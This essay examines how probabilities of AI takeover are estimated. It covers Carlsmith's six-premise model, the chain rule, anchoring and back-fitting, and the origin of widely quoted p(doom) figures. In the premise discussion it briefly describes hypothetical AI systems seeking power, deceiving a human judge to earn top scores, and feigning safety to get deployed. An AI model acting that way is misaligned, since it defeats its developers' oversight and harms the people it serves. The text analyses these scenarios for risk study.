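# Step-by-step models of AI takeover risk and the headline figures

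## Headline figures, step-by-step models and anchoring

Estimates of existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) are probabilities that researchers, executives and forecasters assign to AI systems wiping out humanity or permanently taking control away from it. The event has no precedent, so nobody can calculate its probability from past cases. Some estimators judge the event as a whole. Others split it into steps that would all have to happen, estimate a probability for each step and multiply. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six such steps and got about 5 percent by 2070, which he revised to above 10 percent in 2022.

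If the question is split into steps, someone with no idea how to judge whether AI will end civilisation may still have a sensible view on whether companies will want AI systems that plan and act by themselves. Two people who disagree about the total can also look for the step that causes the disagreement. But hardly anyone who knows the subject starts without a number in mind. Round figures such as 5, 10 or 20 percent are often repeated, and a person who has heard them for years may choose probabilities for the steps that produce a similar total, perhaps without noticing. Splitting the question may therefore fail to remove the influence of these figures. This matters because a calculation makes its result more convincing. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay opposed to the whole practice of estimating these probabilities, argues that because probabilities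 usually come from some grounded method, people tend to trust a risk with a number on it more than a risk described in words, even when the number has no such basis.

### What the figures are figures of

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys or drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies. Carlsmith takes the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord. A future in which people survive but AI systems permanently hold all the power very probably qualifies, but Carlsmith thinks this is disputable enough that he makes it a separate step in his argument.

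P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The event and the time span vary by speaker. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a news report of September 2026, "doom" covers everything from people using AI to design biological weapons to systems that nobody can shut down. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, contrasts this vagueness with the approach of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting and insists on an objective measure and a deadline. The deadline alone can change the answer a great deal. Harford cites a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. Two people who both give a P(doom) of 10 percent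 may therefore disagree sharply, if one means the death of everyone within ten years and the other means a loss of control at any time.

A headline figure is a single probability of AI catastrophe that circulates without a derivation, and often none ever existed. According to Axios, a 10 percent p(doom) inside an AI laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology rather than a measurement. Details also become less clear as figures are repeated. Axios attributes a figure of over 10 percent within the next decade to Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, while L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* attributes 10 percent within ten years to his former colleague Jacob Coxon. Both men may have given such a figure, but a reader who sees only one of the reports can't tell.

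A direct estimate is one probability for the whole event. A decomposition splits the event into premises, gives each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplies these probabilities to get the multiplied estimate. One reason to try decomposition is that direct estimates vary so widely. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal shows the results of a survey in which AI experts estimated the chance of human extinction within five years. Their answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, a spread of ten orders of magnitude.

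### The chain rule

For three events A, B and C, the rule behind every multiplied estimate is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

"Given" means "assuming that this has happened", and the rule fails without it. For example, a parent sometimes has to stay at home when snow closes the school. In a hundred winter school days, snow falls on 20. The school closes on 10 of those 20 days and on no others. The parent stays at home on 8 of the 10 days when the school is closed, and on 2 other days because of a cold. Snow, closure and a parent at home therefore occur together on 8 days in a hundred, and the rule gives the same result: 20/100 × 10/20 × 8/10 = 8 percent.

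Suppose someone instead multiplies the overall frequencies. Snow falls on 20 percent of days, the school closes on 10 percent and the parent is at home on 10 percent. The product is 0.2 percent, one-fortieth of the correct figure, because this calculation treats the three events as independent even though snow causes the other two.

Few estimators would make so crude a mistake, but a milder version is much easier to make. Someone who understands the rule may still fail to fully imagine that it has snowed, and so put the chance of closure at 30 percent instead of 50, and the chance of a day at home at 40 percent instead of 80. The product is then 2.4 percent, less than a third of the right answer. Carlsmith warns that estimators may find it hard to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. This is harder for AI than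 for snow, because one of his later premises has to be judged on the assumption that AI systems have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, which nobody has experienced.

He also worries that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every extra premise pushes the final estimate down. And the catastrophe may happen by some path that breaks one of the premises, so the product is, strictly speaking, a lower bound. But he notes that direct estimates can hide how many separate things must all go wrong, so bias in one method does not prove that the other is better.

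The chain rule is always true because it follows from what probabilities are, so every valid way of dividing the same event into steps must give the same result. Merging the snow and the closure into one step gives 10/100 × 8/10, which is still 8 percent. If an estimator divides the event differently and gets a different result, at least one of the probabilities needs correcting.

### Anchoring, and two ways for a number to get in

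Anchoring is the tendency for people's numerical estimates to move towards a number they have already seen or have in mind. In the classic account, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe how people often make estimates by adjusting an initial value. People typically adjust too little, so different starting points lead to different answers. The starting point may come from the wording of the problem or from a partial computation. Even an uninformative number, taken from a wheel of fortune, shifted people's estimates.

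Unlike the number on a wheel of fortune, a colleague's p(doom) may contain information, so moving towards the view of a well-informed person can be perfectly reasonable. Forecasters therefore distinguish an inside view, which comes from one's own reasoning about the case, from an all-things-considered estimate, which also allows for what others think and for one's own fallibility. Anchoring is a fault when people move further towards a number than the knowledge behind it warrants, which is hard to detect in others or in oneself. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists "anchoring on unjustified probability estimates" among the causes of its author's former belief. But people are poor judges of what caused their own opinions, so even an honest self-diagnosis like this may be wrong.

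An earlier number can influence a decomposition through back-fitting, which means choosing or adjusting the premise probabilities so that their product matches a total already held. An estimator can do this without being dishonest. He multiplies, gets 1 percent, feels that this is too low for how worried he is, and goes back over the premises to find that a couple of his probabilities were too low. Each correction may have a good argument behind it, but he looks only for errors that would raise the product, and he stops when it reaches the number he started with.

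If a model multiplies six equally probable premises, each needs a probability of about 61 percent for a total of 5 percent, 68 percent for 10 percent, and 76 percent for 20 percent. Nobody has evidence about the future of AI precise enough to distinguish 61 percent from 68 percent. An estimator can therefore double the total from 5 to 10 percent without using any figure that a critic could call unreasonable.

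Someone who has good grounds for a direct estimate, and finds that the product of the step probabilities is far from it, has reason to recheck the premises. But once the premises have been revised to fit the direct estimate, the product is no longer independent evidence, and a reader who counts both figures is counting the same evidence twice. An estimator can also leave the premises alone and adjust the product openly. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, Liam Robins recalls doing this when he marked a calculated 37.5 percent that "seemed far too high" down to 3.38 percent.

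Anchoring can also affect each premise separately, even when the estimator has no total in mind. He may have picked up from the people around him a sense of what counts as a sensible answer about each step, or of how worried to be in general, and lean slightly in that direction each time. Carlsmith acknowledges a risk of this kind. The people he talks to most about these issues are heavily selected for being concerned about them, and he expects this to influence his thinking in ways that are difficult to correct. He also says that he tried, hazily, to include such doubts in the probabilities he reported, so his premise figures are already partly all-things-considered estimates.

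Small shifts in each estimate compound when the estimates are multiplied. Six premises at 60 percent multiply to 4.7 percent, while six at 70 percent multiply to 11.8 percent. Anchors other than a p(doom) can also shift the estimates, and they can shift them downwards. Tversky and Kahneman call even odds a natural starting point when people judge a likelihood, and an estimator who drifts towards 50 percent on each of six premises will end near 1.6 percent, however high the figures he has heard.

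Back-fitting makes the product match the total the estimator already held. If each premise's estimate is instead pulled separately, the product need not match that total, and the effect on it depends on the number of premises.

### Four questions to put to each case

The record of a published estimate may show the order in which the work was done, the alternative calculations and the revisions, but it doesn't show what the estimator was thinking. A reader can use four questions to look for these details.

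1. Were the total and the parts estimated separately, and do they agree? Ideally the estimator writes down a direct estimate, puts it away, and then judges the premises without multiplying until the end. Someone who watches the running product can steer it. Agreement after separate work gives each figure some support; agreement after mutual adjustment gives none. A clear disagreement that the estimator published and left standing is good evidence against back-fitting.

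2. Does the answer change when the event is cut differently? The estimator can merge premises, add some, or ask for the probability of survival instead of catastrophe. If a total falls steadily as the premises multiply, the method is contributing to it. A total that stays put is harder to interpret, because a person who has a number in mind can reproduce it under any division. Carlsmith recut his own argument and doubted that this did much to remove framing effects, since he had grown used to his original premises. Recuts by different people would be worth more.

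3. When the total was revised, which premises moved, and was that published? New evidence usually bears on some premises more than others. Faster progress in AI, for example, makes it likelier that dangerous systems become feasible by a given date and may have no bearing on whether humanity could recover from a disaster. A revision that names the premises lets a reader check whether the evidence fits the change. A new total alone, which is all that Carlsmith's 2022 note supplies, leaves open whether he rethought the steps or the conclusion.

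4. Had the estimator seen someone else's number first? For specialists the answer is nearly always yes, so exposure by itself distinguishes little. The useful cases are those where some estimators had seen a figure and others had not, or where a record shows what an estimator thought beforehand.

### Why agreement proves little, and disagreement too

Suppose a step-by-step model gives a 10 percent risk of AI takeover, the same as a popular headline figure. The estimator may have anchored on that figure. Alternatively, the estimator and the people who repeat the figure may have read the same papers, watched the same systems misbehave and drawn the same conclusion. The headline figure may also have started as the result of a step-by-step model, with people leaving out the premises as they repeated it.

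A story from the investigation of the 1986 space shuttle disaster shows how alike these cases look. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission, recounted in Physics Today (1988) how he asked three engineers and a manager to each write down the probability that a flight would fail because of its engines. The engineers all put it at about 1 in 200. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, but gave 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him. NASA's senior officials had given the same figure to a safety officer who wanted explosive charges on the shuttle so that ground control could destroy it if it fell towards a city.

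The engineers agreed with one another, and the manager agreed with his superiors. The natural explanation is that the engineers all knew the engines and the manager was repeating an official number. Feynman does not draw this conclusion, and the slips could not have established it, since the engineers too may have had a figure going round among them. The better test is to ask where a number came from. The safety officer started from the fact that one rocket in 25 had failed before, and he put the danger from the shuttle at about 1 in 100. An outsider can dispute the step from 1 in 25 to 1 in 100, but the officials gave no such step for their figure.

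An estimate can differ from the headline figure and still be influenced by it, because an anchor usually pulls a judgement only part of the way towards itself. An estimator who would have said 2 percent without hearing any figure might hear 10 percent and then give her premises probabilities that multiply to 5 percent. She may sincerely present this as a correction of the prevailing alarm, since it is half the headline figure, but it is also two and a half times what she would otherwise have said. Another estimator may distrust the headline figure and overcorrect, in which case it has still influenced his estimate.

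Direct and multiplied estimates can also differ when no headline figure is involved. Tversky and Kahneman reported that people tend to overestimate the probability that every event in a series will happen, because they start from the probability of a single event and adjust downward too little. Based on that finding, even a person who had never heard of p(doom) could give a direct estimate of a catastrophe with many steps that is higher than their multiplied estimate.

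The two figures also sometimes differ because they cover different events. Carlsmith's 5 percent is for a catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions. The figure of over 10 percent that Axios reported in September 2026 is for human extinction within a decade. The difference between these two numbers therefore doesn't measure anchoring.

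## Where the circulated figures come from

Most of the well-known figures for AI catastrophe began as someone's answer to a direct question in an interview, a survey or a social media post. The main exception is Toby Ord's one in ten, which he has explained as the product of two probabilities. The figures cover such different events and deadlines that someone who has "10 percent" in mind when they start assigning probabilities to a model's premises may be thinking of any of half a dozen claims.

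### Toby Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years at about one in ten. Unaligned AI means systems whose goals differ from the ones people wanted them to have. The figure appears in a table with his estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers. He warns that each estimate could easily be three times too low or too high, which for unaligned AI gives a range of about 3 to 30 percent.

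In an interview about the book, he explained the 10 percent figure using two other estimates. He gave a 50 percent chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century and, if it does, an 80 percent chance that humanity stays in charge of its future. That leaves a 20 percent chance that it loses control, and half of 20 percent is 10 percent. He based the 50 percent on what he took to be the general view of AI experts. The 20 percent is his own judgement, and most of the disagreement about AI risk is about this number.

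The estimate of the total may also have come before the estimates of its parts. In the book, Ord recommends starting from a probability that reflects one's overall impression and then adjusting it for the evidence, instead of starting near zero and waiting for proof. This resembles the procedure Tversky and Kahneman describe, though starting from an impression does not necessarily lead to too little adjustment.

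Even a breakdown this simple is useful. Someone who accepts Ord's one in five but now thinks smarter-than-human AI is nearly certain this century should put the overall risk at about 20 percent. If they still quote 10 percent, they should explain why they have lowered the one in five.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, gave a similar sketch to Australia's ABC in 2023, with a figure of about 20 percent. His inputs included a 50 percent probability that AI reaches human-level capabilities within a decade and a more than 50 percent likelihood that AI systems or people would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25 percent, so his figure is not simply their product. He may have allowed for attacks that humanity survives, or he may already have had 20 percent in mind.

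### The surveys of AI researchers

The 5 percent that journalists attribute to AI researchers dates from 2016, when AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, first surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The survey asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence will arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to give probabilities for five kinds of long-run outcome. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5 percent for the worst kind, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". That figure is conditional on such machines arriving, has no time limit, and includes any outcome a respondent considers about as bad as extinction.

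AI Impacts later added more direct questions. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the answers from 2022 and 2023 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one version, respondents gave the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent in both years. In another version, respondents gave the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome. The median answer was 10 percent in both years.

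These medians are in the wrong order. Being wiped out because people lose control of AI systems is one way of being wiped out by AI advances, so it can't be more probable than the broader event. The broader event also includes other routes, such as a government using an obedient AI system to design a virus. Anyone who gave 5 percent to the broader event and 10 percent to the narrower one would be contradicting themselves, because the total for all routes can't be lower than the figure for one of them.

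No respondent did this, because each saw only one version. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have held similar views, and coherent answers to the narrower question should have been no higher overall than answers to the broader one. The means show the same pattern as the medians, which are a crude test because people answer in round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5 to 10 percent. In 2023 the means were 16.2 percent for the broad version and 19.4 percent for loss of control. Given the number of respondents and the spread of their answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. The gap was wider in 2022, at 15.7 against 20.5 percent, but there were far fewer respondents.

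Some respondents may have read the narrower question as assuming that people will be unable to control AI, and so estimated only how likely catastrophe would be in that case. Others may have found the catastrophe easier to believe when the question gave a cause. The second explanation is more troubling for step-by-step models. Carlsmith worried that multiplying premises lowers the total, but describing a particular route to disaster may also raise an estimate.

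The form of the question seems to have mattered elsewhere in the survey too. In 2023 AI Impacts again asked respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence and divide 100 percent among five outcomes. On average they gave 9 percent to the extremely bad one. Respondents who judged extinction or disempowerment by itself, without that assumption, gave an average of 16.2 percent. Both medians were 5 percent, and Grace and colleagues regard the answers as mostly consistent. They may be, if some people expect disaster from weaker systems or don't count disempowerment as extremely bad. But people may also give each outcome a lower probability when they have to divide 100 percent among five.

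A third version of the direct question asked only about the next hundred years. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 14.4 percent. The mean is lower than for the version with no deadline, as it should be. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts also treats the answer as a minimum, reasoning that a person who gives 5 percent for the next century must give at least 5 percent for all time.

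The newest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median answer to the broad question doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. The doubling does not mean that researchers became twice as worried, because so many answers are at 5 and 10 percent that a modest shift between them can move the median from one to the other.

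It is less clear whether the loss-of-control version still draws the higher answers. Portfolio gives a mean of 18.2 percent for all three versions together, almost the same as for the broad version alone. The other two must therefore have averaged about 18 percent between them, but one could have been well above the other. The evidence for the incoherence therefore comes from 2022 and 2023.

The results are new, but AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, long before the incidents that alarmed the public in the summer of 2026. It invited researchers at nearly 20,000 addresses, and about 10 percent responded. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it drew its list. The answers also vary so much that the median of 10 percent summarizes them poorly. Hanania, in *Which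 Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of respondents gave 1 percent or less and a quarter gave 25 percent or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

Press coverage of the 2023 results left out much of this detail. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says the headlines of January 2024 all repeated versions of one claim, a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. They omitted the alternative of disempowerment. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* also added loss of control, reporting a 5 percent chance that AI will "become uncontrollable" and wipe out humanity, although the median was 10 percent when AI Impacts asked about loss of control.

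### The survey of AI safety leaders

A higher figure comes from a survey of attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers asked them for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. The middle half of the answers lay between 14 and 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent.

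The question did not mention AI, so strictly these are not p(doom) figures. One respondent said that most of their probability came from later effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. AI is presumably the main concern for most of the group, but its share of the probability cannot be worked out from the survey.

Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. Several said that permanent disempowerment need not be an existential catastrophe if human values survive it. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that such a future may not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind were around. These two respondents could give different probabilities even if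 they agreed about what will happen.

People who think the risk is tiny rarely make a career of studying it, and the organisers acknowledge that the group leans towards concern. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos to read and then polled them. The organisers replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. The memos he complained about were also about which risks deserve more resources, so respondents are unlikely to have taken a probability from them. They are more likely to have been influenced by years of reading one another's work, so their 59 estimates are not independent.

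### Hinton and Musk

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, initially gave no specific estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. When a CBS interviewer asked him for one in March 2023, he laughed and put it somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", then added that it was not inconceivable, according to the partial transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*.

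By the following year he was giving 10 to 20 percent. He explained the figure in a public question-and-answer session in June 2024 with METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. His own impression was that the existential risk is above 50 percent, but he gave a lower figure to take into account the opinions of others who think the risk is lower.

Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, one of the most quoted numbers in the debate, is one he openly adjusted towards other people's numbers. Forecasters would call it his all-things-considered estimate, and would call his unadjusted figure of above 50 percent his inside view. The adjustment is legitimate, but anyone who treats the adjusted figure as Hinton's independent judgement and averages it with other experts' estimates counts those experts' views twice. The figure above 50 percent, which he generally doesn't share, is the one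 to use for finding out what his own reasoning adds.

Elon Musk's 20 percent is tied to the same number. At the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, in March 2024, he said there was some chance that AI would end humanity and that he probably agreed with Hinton on about 10 or 20 percent. Headlines reported only the higher figure. TechSpot quotes Hinton as saying in a later interview that he was in "the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk" on a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI systems will take over, which he called "just a wild guess".

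Each man has cited the other in support of the same range, and neither gave a calculation. They may have reached that range separately, but a newspaper that prints both figures is not giving readers two independent opinions. The event being estimated also changed as the figures circulated, from the end of humanity to a takeover that people might survive.

Hinton himself treats the number as a guess. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* repeats his remark to CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" and is "just giving you their gut feeling". Still, a wild guess by someone who understands neural networks may be informative, and Hinton evidently gives his colleagues' guesses enough weight to lower his own estimate from above 50 percent to below 20.

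### Amodei

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave his range of 10 to 25 percent in a 2023 interview on the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show*. He was estimating the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. He included failures of the AI systems themselves, their misuse by people, organisations or states, and society being unable to cope. He gave no time frame or calculation.

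Two years later he told Axios there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". He may have revised his estimate to the top of his earlier range, or he may have been restating the range quickly. The wording is also vaguer, since it could cover a war fought with AI weapons that left most of humanity's prospects intact.

Carlsmith's total covers only disasters caused by power-seeking AI systems, while Amodei's range also includes misuse and social collapse. A person could consistently accept both by assigning 5 percent to a takeover and another 10 percent to misuse and social collapse. An estimator who adjusts the probabilities of a takeover model's premises until they multiply to about 20 percent, because people at the AI companies say 20 percent, is using a figure for a much larger class of disasters.

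### September 2026

These figures had already circulated for years among people who follow AI when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. He wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out everyone before the decade is over, but he attached no probability to that claim. Axios reported more than 110 million views for the post within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at greater than 10 percent. The press reports mention no calculation behind his estimate.

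Some coverage soon merged the two statements. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger correctly, but the summary above the article says that Anthropic researchers see more than a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity "this decade", which combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline. This shortens the period from ten years to about four and so more than doubles the risk per year. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), which passed on a BBC report, kept the period as the next decade, as did Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

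News coverage then linked the figure to Hinton, who is more famous than Hubinger. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. The probability, event and period are all nearly the same as Hubinger's, and Hinton's wording reads like a judgment on a figure already under discussion. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* turned this into a statement by Hinton that there is a 10 percent chance. Anyone who saw the figure linked to both Hubinger and Hinton could easily have counted two estimates.

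NDTV mentions another 10 percent estimate a few lines further down. In a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, more than 270 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years at 10 percent if developers and governments add no further safeguards. Catastrophic harm here means more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A single severe hurricane can do $100 billion of damage, so this estimate measures something very different from Hubinger's.

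Other insiders gave higher figures or none. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two estimates for human extinction: approximately 50 percent, over no stated period, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown, from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and had just joined its board, gave no percentage. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This is vaguer than a percentage, but it specifies an event and roughly a period, which many of the percentages don't.

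A round figure can also come from language models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the result of asking 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' broad question. Developers train such models on enormous amounts of published text, including news reports of surveys and famous people's estimates, so the 10 percent probably repeats what people had already written. People who have spent years reading the same reports may also be repeating what they read.

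### The figures side by side

| Figure | Event | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 10% (2020) | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Next 100 years | Overall judgement, explained as 50% × 20% |
| AI Impacts, median 5% (2016) | "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | No limit | Survey with five possible outcomes |
| AI Impacts, median 5% (2022 and 2023), 10% (December 2024) | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment from AI advances | No limit | Survey, direct estimates |
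| AI Impacts, median 10% (2022 and 2023) | The same outcome through loss of control | No limit | Survey, direct estimates |
| Safety leaders, median 25%, mean 34% (February 2026) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | Survey, 59 direct estimates |
| Hinton, 10–20% (2024) | Existential catastrophe or AI takeover | None given | Own impression above 50%, lowered for others' views |
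| Musk, 10–20%, often quoted as 20% (2024) | End of humanity | None given | Direct estimate, citing Hinton |
| Amodei, 10–25% (2023) | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, including misuse | None given | Direct estimate |
| Hubinger, above 10% (September 2026) | Human extinction | Next decade | Direct estimate |

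## Carlsmith's six premises: five percent in 2021, above ten in 2022

Carlsmith's 2021 report gives a probability and a written reason for each of six premises, so a reader who disagrees with the 5 percent estimate can see which premise they would change. In May 2022 he added a note raising the estimate to more than 10 percent, but he did not revise the premises or their probabilities, so the later figure has much less supporting argument.

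### The premises

All six premises concern what happens by 2070. Carlsmith chose that year because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether the claims come true. The premises are about APS systems, his term for AI systems with three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they have strategic awareness, meaning they represent fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Such a system may have a reason to seek power even if nobody wanted it to, because power helps with almost any objective.

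| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some APS systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
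| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith hardly argues for the first premise. The 65 percent is his own forecast of AI progress, based on other research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He encourages readers with a different forecast to use theirs.

Carlsmith gives the second premise 80 percent mainly because planning and strategic awareness seem necessary or very useful for many of the tasks people want AI to do. He uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer safer ones. The remaining 20 percent mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems do the work instead. He distrusts his own sense that a given task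 obviously needs a system that plans.

The third premise takes the most explaining. Developers search for a system that performs well on some measure of behaviour, but they don't directly control or understand the objectives of the system they find. In a Harvard talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2022) described a system that learns to get ten out of ten from a human judge. The system could earn that score by behaving well or, if it were clever enough, by deceiving the judge.

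Even so, he gives this premise only 40 percent. A system only has to be safe in the situations it actually encounters, and developers can limit its abilities and monitor it. Training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. A dangerous system could get deployed by pretending to be safe, but only if it cared about being deployed and nobody caught it, and developers will be watching for this. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems in systems that aren't deceptive.

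If the first three premises hold, somebody probably has a system that is both dangerous and tempting to use. Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to use such systems and the others to feel pressure to follow, so he gives the fourth premise a 65 percent probability. His doubts come largely from the possibility of warning shots, smaller failures that frighten people into acting before a large one. Companies and governments also have strong reasons to avoid a mistake costing a trillion dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

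He gives the fifth premise 40 percent because damage equal to six hurricanes is still very far from the end of human control. Serious failures might lead to product recalls, new laws, or worldwide bans that had seemed out of the question. But a world that has already let AI systems do this much damage is in a dire position. In the talk, he thought it quite likely that people would see the problem clearly and carry on anyway, and the response to Covid-19 had not encouraged him.

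He gives the sixth premise 95 percent and admits that he hasn't thought about it very much. Some people hope that AI systems in charge of the world would create a good future of their own accord, and he allows a small chance of that.

Premises 3, 4 and 5 multiply to 10.4 percent, while the other three multiply to 49 percent. Most of the reduction to 5 percent therefore comes from the three premises about whether people can build safe systems, refrain from using unsafe ones and recover from failures. Past experience is also least useful for estimating these three.

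### How firm the 5 percent was

In a footnote, Carlsmith reports that using low-end and high-end values for all six premises gave an overall probability from about 0.1 to about 40 percent. The inputs don't have to be extreme to produce such a wide range, since six premises at 32 percent each multiply to about 0.1 percent, and six at 86 percent multiply to about 40 percent.

The two ends of the range assume that Carlsmith is wrong in the same direction about every premise. If his errors were independent, some would cancel out, and he got a narrower range when he drew the values at random. But he warns that random draws miss some correlations. A person who is too relaxed about AI in general will probably be too relaxed about several premises at once.

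In the same footnote, he says his own estimate also varied between about 1 and 10 percent, depending on his mood and on which considerations were on his mind. If the first five premises change by the same proportion, each has to rise by about 15 percent of its value to bring the total from 5.1 to 10 percent, or fall by about 28 percent (from 65 to 47, for example, or from 40 to 29) to bring it down to 1 percent. A change of mood gives him no new evidence about regulation or computer security, so if it can move the total tenfold, a general level of worry probably affects many of the premises together.

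The precision of the inputs matters less, but it isn't negligible. All six probabilities are multiples of five percent. If each could be off by up to 2.5 percentage points in either direction, the product could be anywhere from 3.9 to 6.6 percent.

Carlsmith also said that he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all the premises. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. A system without all the APS properties might also seek power. That would bring his 2021 estimate to 6 or 7 percent, though nearly everyone quotes the 5 percent figure.

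The amount to add was a loose judgement. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the 2021 forum post announcing the report, Carlsmith wrote that he didn't see such cases as more than about half of the risk. Adding a point or two to the 5 percent estimate would make them between a sixth and a little over a quarter of the total. If they made up half, the total would be about 10 percent with no change to any premise.

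### Signs of back-fitting and signs against it

Carlsmith, whose own probabilities multiplied to 5.1 percent, knew other people's estimates. In the same discussion, he named the public ones that came to mind most readily: Ord's 10 percent by 2100, the 5 percent median of the first AI Impacts survey, and the 5 percent chance of extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100 in a 2008 survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford.

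Carlsmith's deadline was thirty years earlier than Ord's, and he counted only catastrophes from power-seeking AI, so a careful attempt to match these figures would have produced a lower estimate. But people can be influenced by a figure without making these adjustments, so the mismatch doesn't rule out anchoring.

One reader of the draft thought that many people worried about AI start with an estimate like 25 or 70 percent, fear sounding like cranks, and look for a way to justify something between 1 and 10 percent. He said he had no idea whether this applied to Carlsmith. Carlsmith replied that he had tried neither to lowball nor to exaggerate, and that both biases are hard to eliminate. He was open to 5 percent being too low, but it sometimes seemed too high to him.

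He published no figures from before he worked out the premises. A direct estimate from that time would have been the best evidence. He did describe how his views changed during the work. He came to think that systems without all the APS properties might handle many more applications than he had assumed, which is a reason for a lower probability on premise 2. He had also thought of alignment as giving AI systems objectives that would be safe at almost any level of capability, and he realised that it would be enough to prevent them from seeking power in the situations they actually face. That is a reason for a lower probability on premise 3. These changes suggest that he was thinking about the steps and not just filling them in to suit a total.

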